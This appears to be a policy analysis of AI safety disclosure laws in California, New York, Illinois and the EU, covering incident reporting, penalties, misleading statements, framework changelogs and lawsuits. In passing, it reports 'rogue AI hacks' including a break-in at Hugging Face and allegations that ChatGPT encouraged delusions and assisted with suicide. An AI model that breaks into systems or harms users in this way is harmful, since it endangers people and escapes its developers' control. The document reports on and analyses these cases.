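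A large developer has to publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside testers. It chooses its own thresholds, but breaks the law if it doesn't follow its framework. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

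Other information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public can't request these reports. From 2027 the Office will publish anonymised totals, so researchers won't be able to compare a lab's system card with the incidents it reported.

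The law defines these incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, called this a mistake.

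OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, still listed better incident reporting among the things California needed.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This should make omissions easier to spot, except when the developer never wrote the information down.

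Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which apply to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005% of a year's revenue.

### What counts as a false or misleading statement?

SB 53 bars all frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their framework.

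The word "misleading" could cover half-truths, such as reporting a good result on blocking requests about biological weapons while omitting a much worse one from a harder test. The ban would not normally cover a similar half-truth about bias or self-harm, because those subjects do not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

The final text has an exception for statements made in good faith that were also reasonable under the circumstances. A statement has to pass both tests. Here is how three invented cases might turn out:

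- A lab states that a filter covers every conversation, although its managers know it has been switched off for some customers. The statement was not made in good faith, so the exception doesn't apply.
- The managers sincerely believe the filter is on, but nobody has checked for a year. They acted in good faith, but a court could find the statement unreasonable.
- A lab concludes from careful tests that a risk is low, and an outside reviewer interprets the same tests differently. The exception probably protects the lab even if the reviewer turns out to be right.

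The exception therefore gives overconfident labs a reason to check their claims, and the attorney general doesn't always have to prove that a lab meant to deceive. But the exception also protects much of the optimism that accounting researchers measure, because when the evidence is unclear, a lab can often defend an optimistic judgement as reasonable.

Legislators added the exception in late amendments, which also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another Assembly analysis, but the final law does not require them.

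### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's bill text copies most of California's law, including the size thresholds, the redaction rules, and the ban on misleading statements with its good-faith exception.

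New York's law is stricter than California's in several ways. Large developers must describe their safety procedures "in detail", a phrase that California's equivalent clause lacks. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, name their main owners and help fund the office's work. Failing to register costs $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026).

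In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of whether large developers comply with its AI safety law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits and the duty to have a framework begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The maximum penalties match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

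### Could Washington override the states?

At the end of November 2026, no federal statute overrode these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

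Congress has more power to do so. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. But in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", which would let states keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast expects the bill to change in that direction once Democrats take control of the House in January.

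### The EU's rules

The EU AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of these models must publish a summary of the content used for training and, with some exceptions for open-source models, keep technical documentation for regulators. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

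The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, which covers the tests and the reasons for releasing the model. They have to publish summaries of these documents only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive commercial information.

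The main reader of an EU safety report is a regulator, who can see more than the public and ask for further documents. This makes impression management harder, but it may also leave outside researchers with little to study. The Commission can fine a provider for violations such as giving it misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million.

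### Comparison with environmental rules

| Tool | Environmental example | California and New York | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on misleading claims | Britain's anti-greenwashing rule for financial products | Yes, for catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Covers information given to the Commission; general consumer law covers advertising |
| Duty to substantiate | EU companies need a verified plan behind claims about future performance | Partial: large developers summarise their assessments and results | Yes, mostly to the AI Office |
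| Standard indicators | The Toxics Release Inventory | Standard topics, but no standard safety figures | Standard topics, but no standard safety scores |
| Assurance | The EU requires limited assurance for the largest companies | None, but large developers disclose how far outsiders were involved | The Code calls for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Penalties | Britain can fine companies up to 10% of turnover | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

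Lawmakers have mostly adopted the bans and penalties. They have done the least to require standard indicators, although the best evidence that disclosure rules change conduct comes from rules that require specific figures, such as the number of mine safety violations. Two labs can both comply with SB 53 and still publish results that can't be compared, because each lab chose its own tests and thresholds.

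SB 53 also protects staff who report violations. These protections could matter as much as the published documents, because an employee's complaint exposed DWS when outsiders could see only its marketing.

### Do developers have to explain revisions?

California and New York require a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. According to Zhu, under the EU Code, signatories review their frameworks at least once a year and give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed.

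Zhu argues that neither approach guarantees that readers will learn what changed. A developer could write that it had "made its security commitments more flexible to reflect experience" without listing the four promises it weakened. In their accounts of the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, developers left 60% of material changes unannounced or only partly announced. The figure was 67% for the five revisions completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law by, but they show no improvement since it took effect.

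Zhu proposes an "enumeration duty", which would make developers list every material change to a commitment and state whether the change strengthened or weakened it. For example, a developer might list a change in the frequency of security audits from "every year" to "regularly" and label it as weaker. Anthropic already goes beyond California's rule in one document, a compliance framework with an itemised changelog. But it has removed the three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

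The proposal has practical problems. Anthropic would have had to list 86 changes for version 3.0 of its main framework, and readers could miss the most important ones. Developers would also decide what counts as material and might describe the weakening of a commitment as a clarification. Some changes both strengthen and weaken a commitment, so even an honest developer would struggle to give them a single label.

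Regulators could address most of these problems by requiring developers to publish the old and new wording side by side, with the most important changes first. Developers should also keep old versions online. This should take little work, because they have both texts and know what they meant to change. Regulators could then check whether the comparison leaves out any changes or labels weaker wording "stronger". Unlike an omission, that label would be a false statement, which could break California's ban on such statements if it concerned catastrophic risk.

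An enumeration duty therefore looks like one of the cheaper improvements available, and it doesn't depend on better ways to measure AI risk.

### Lawsuits under general law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave other legal duties in place, so prosecutors and private groups can also use older laws against AI companies. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

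These allegations are unproven. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI made specific claims about safety or only general ones, and what it knew when it made them. Internal test results and complaints could show what the company knew, as internal evidence did in the Frankfurt prosecutors' case.

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The nonprofits' legal claims are also untested. Unlike the attorneys general, the nonprofits are using candid statements as evidence, which could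 make executives more careful about giving such warnings.

Federal agencies have acted against false claims about AI products that were specific enough to check. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 after the SEC accused them of exaggerating their use of AI. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings. In 2025, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when a test on general content had found it 53% accurate. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without evidence.

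### Proposals for common standards

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, has published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI in their financial and sustainability reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that developers should first decide who a report is for. One document is unlikely to serve both an investor, who may want to know who on the board is responsible for risk, and a researcher, who wants test results.

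Wallace and Allison-Hope also want AI reports to follow established principles such as comparability, consistency, timeliness and accuracy. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which is a client of Allison-Hope's, but both have decades of experience in sustainability reporting. However, Boiral's study of top-graded reports showed that such principles are not enough by themselves.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for models that anyone can download. The developer would disclose which other models it built on, how it trained the model to behave safely, and how the safeguards performed in tests. The card could help with models too small to meet the legal thresholds. They would also link the card to the model's licence and usage policy, so that restrictions on use had legal force.

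### Objections to stricter rules

The science of measuring AI risk is immature, so a standard test could soon become useless or reward labs for training to pass it. Singer and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave society exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. One of them has since joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that required transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

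This is a good argument against a single official safety score, but a weaker one against requiring labs to report figures on what they did, such as how many days outside testers had before a launch. Regulators could require these figures now and add measures of risk as the science improves.

Security is a stronger reason for limiting what labs publish than for limiting what they tell regulators, although a leak from a government office could also do harm. Cost matters more for small developers, so the state laws place their heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. Regulators still have to pay for staff who can understand the reports, and New York charges large developers for this.

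The hardest objection to answer is that liability for false statements could make labs less candid. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* debated whether the law's penalties would discourage labs from discussing catastrophic risk. One argued that the penalties do more good than harm if the law also requires labs to publish enough detail. Otherwise a lab could reduce its risk of being penalized by writing less, much as some companies have stopped talking about their environmental work.

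SB 53 requires large developers to publish some detail, but its penalties give them a reason to hide mistakes. Suppose a lab breaks a promise in its framework and expects the maximum penalty for every violation the attorney general discovers. It pays $1 million if it admits the breach, but $2 million if it is caught falsely claiming to have kept the promise, because the false claim is a second violation. Lying is cheaper on average if the chance of being caught is below 50%.

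If the attorney general sought just $100,000 from labs that admitted a breach, lying would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught was below 5%. SB 53 ties penalties to the severity of the violation and doesn't mention a discount for admitting a breach, but an attorney general could announce one. A lab could still protect itself by making vaguer promises in its next framework.
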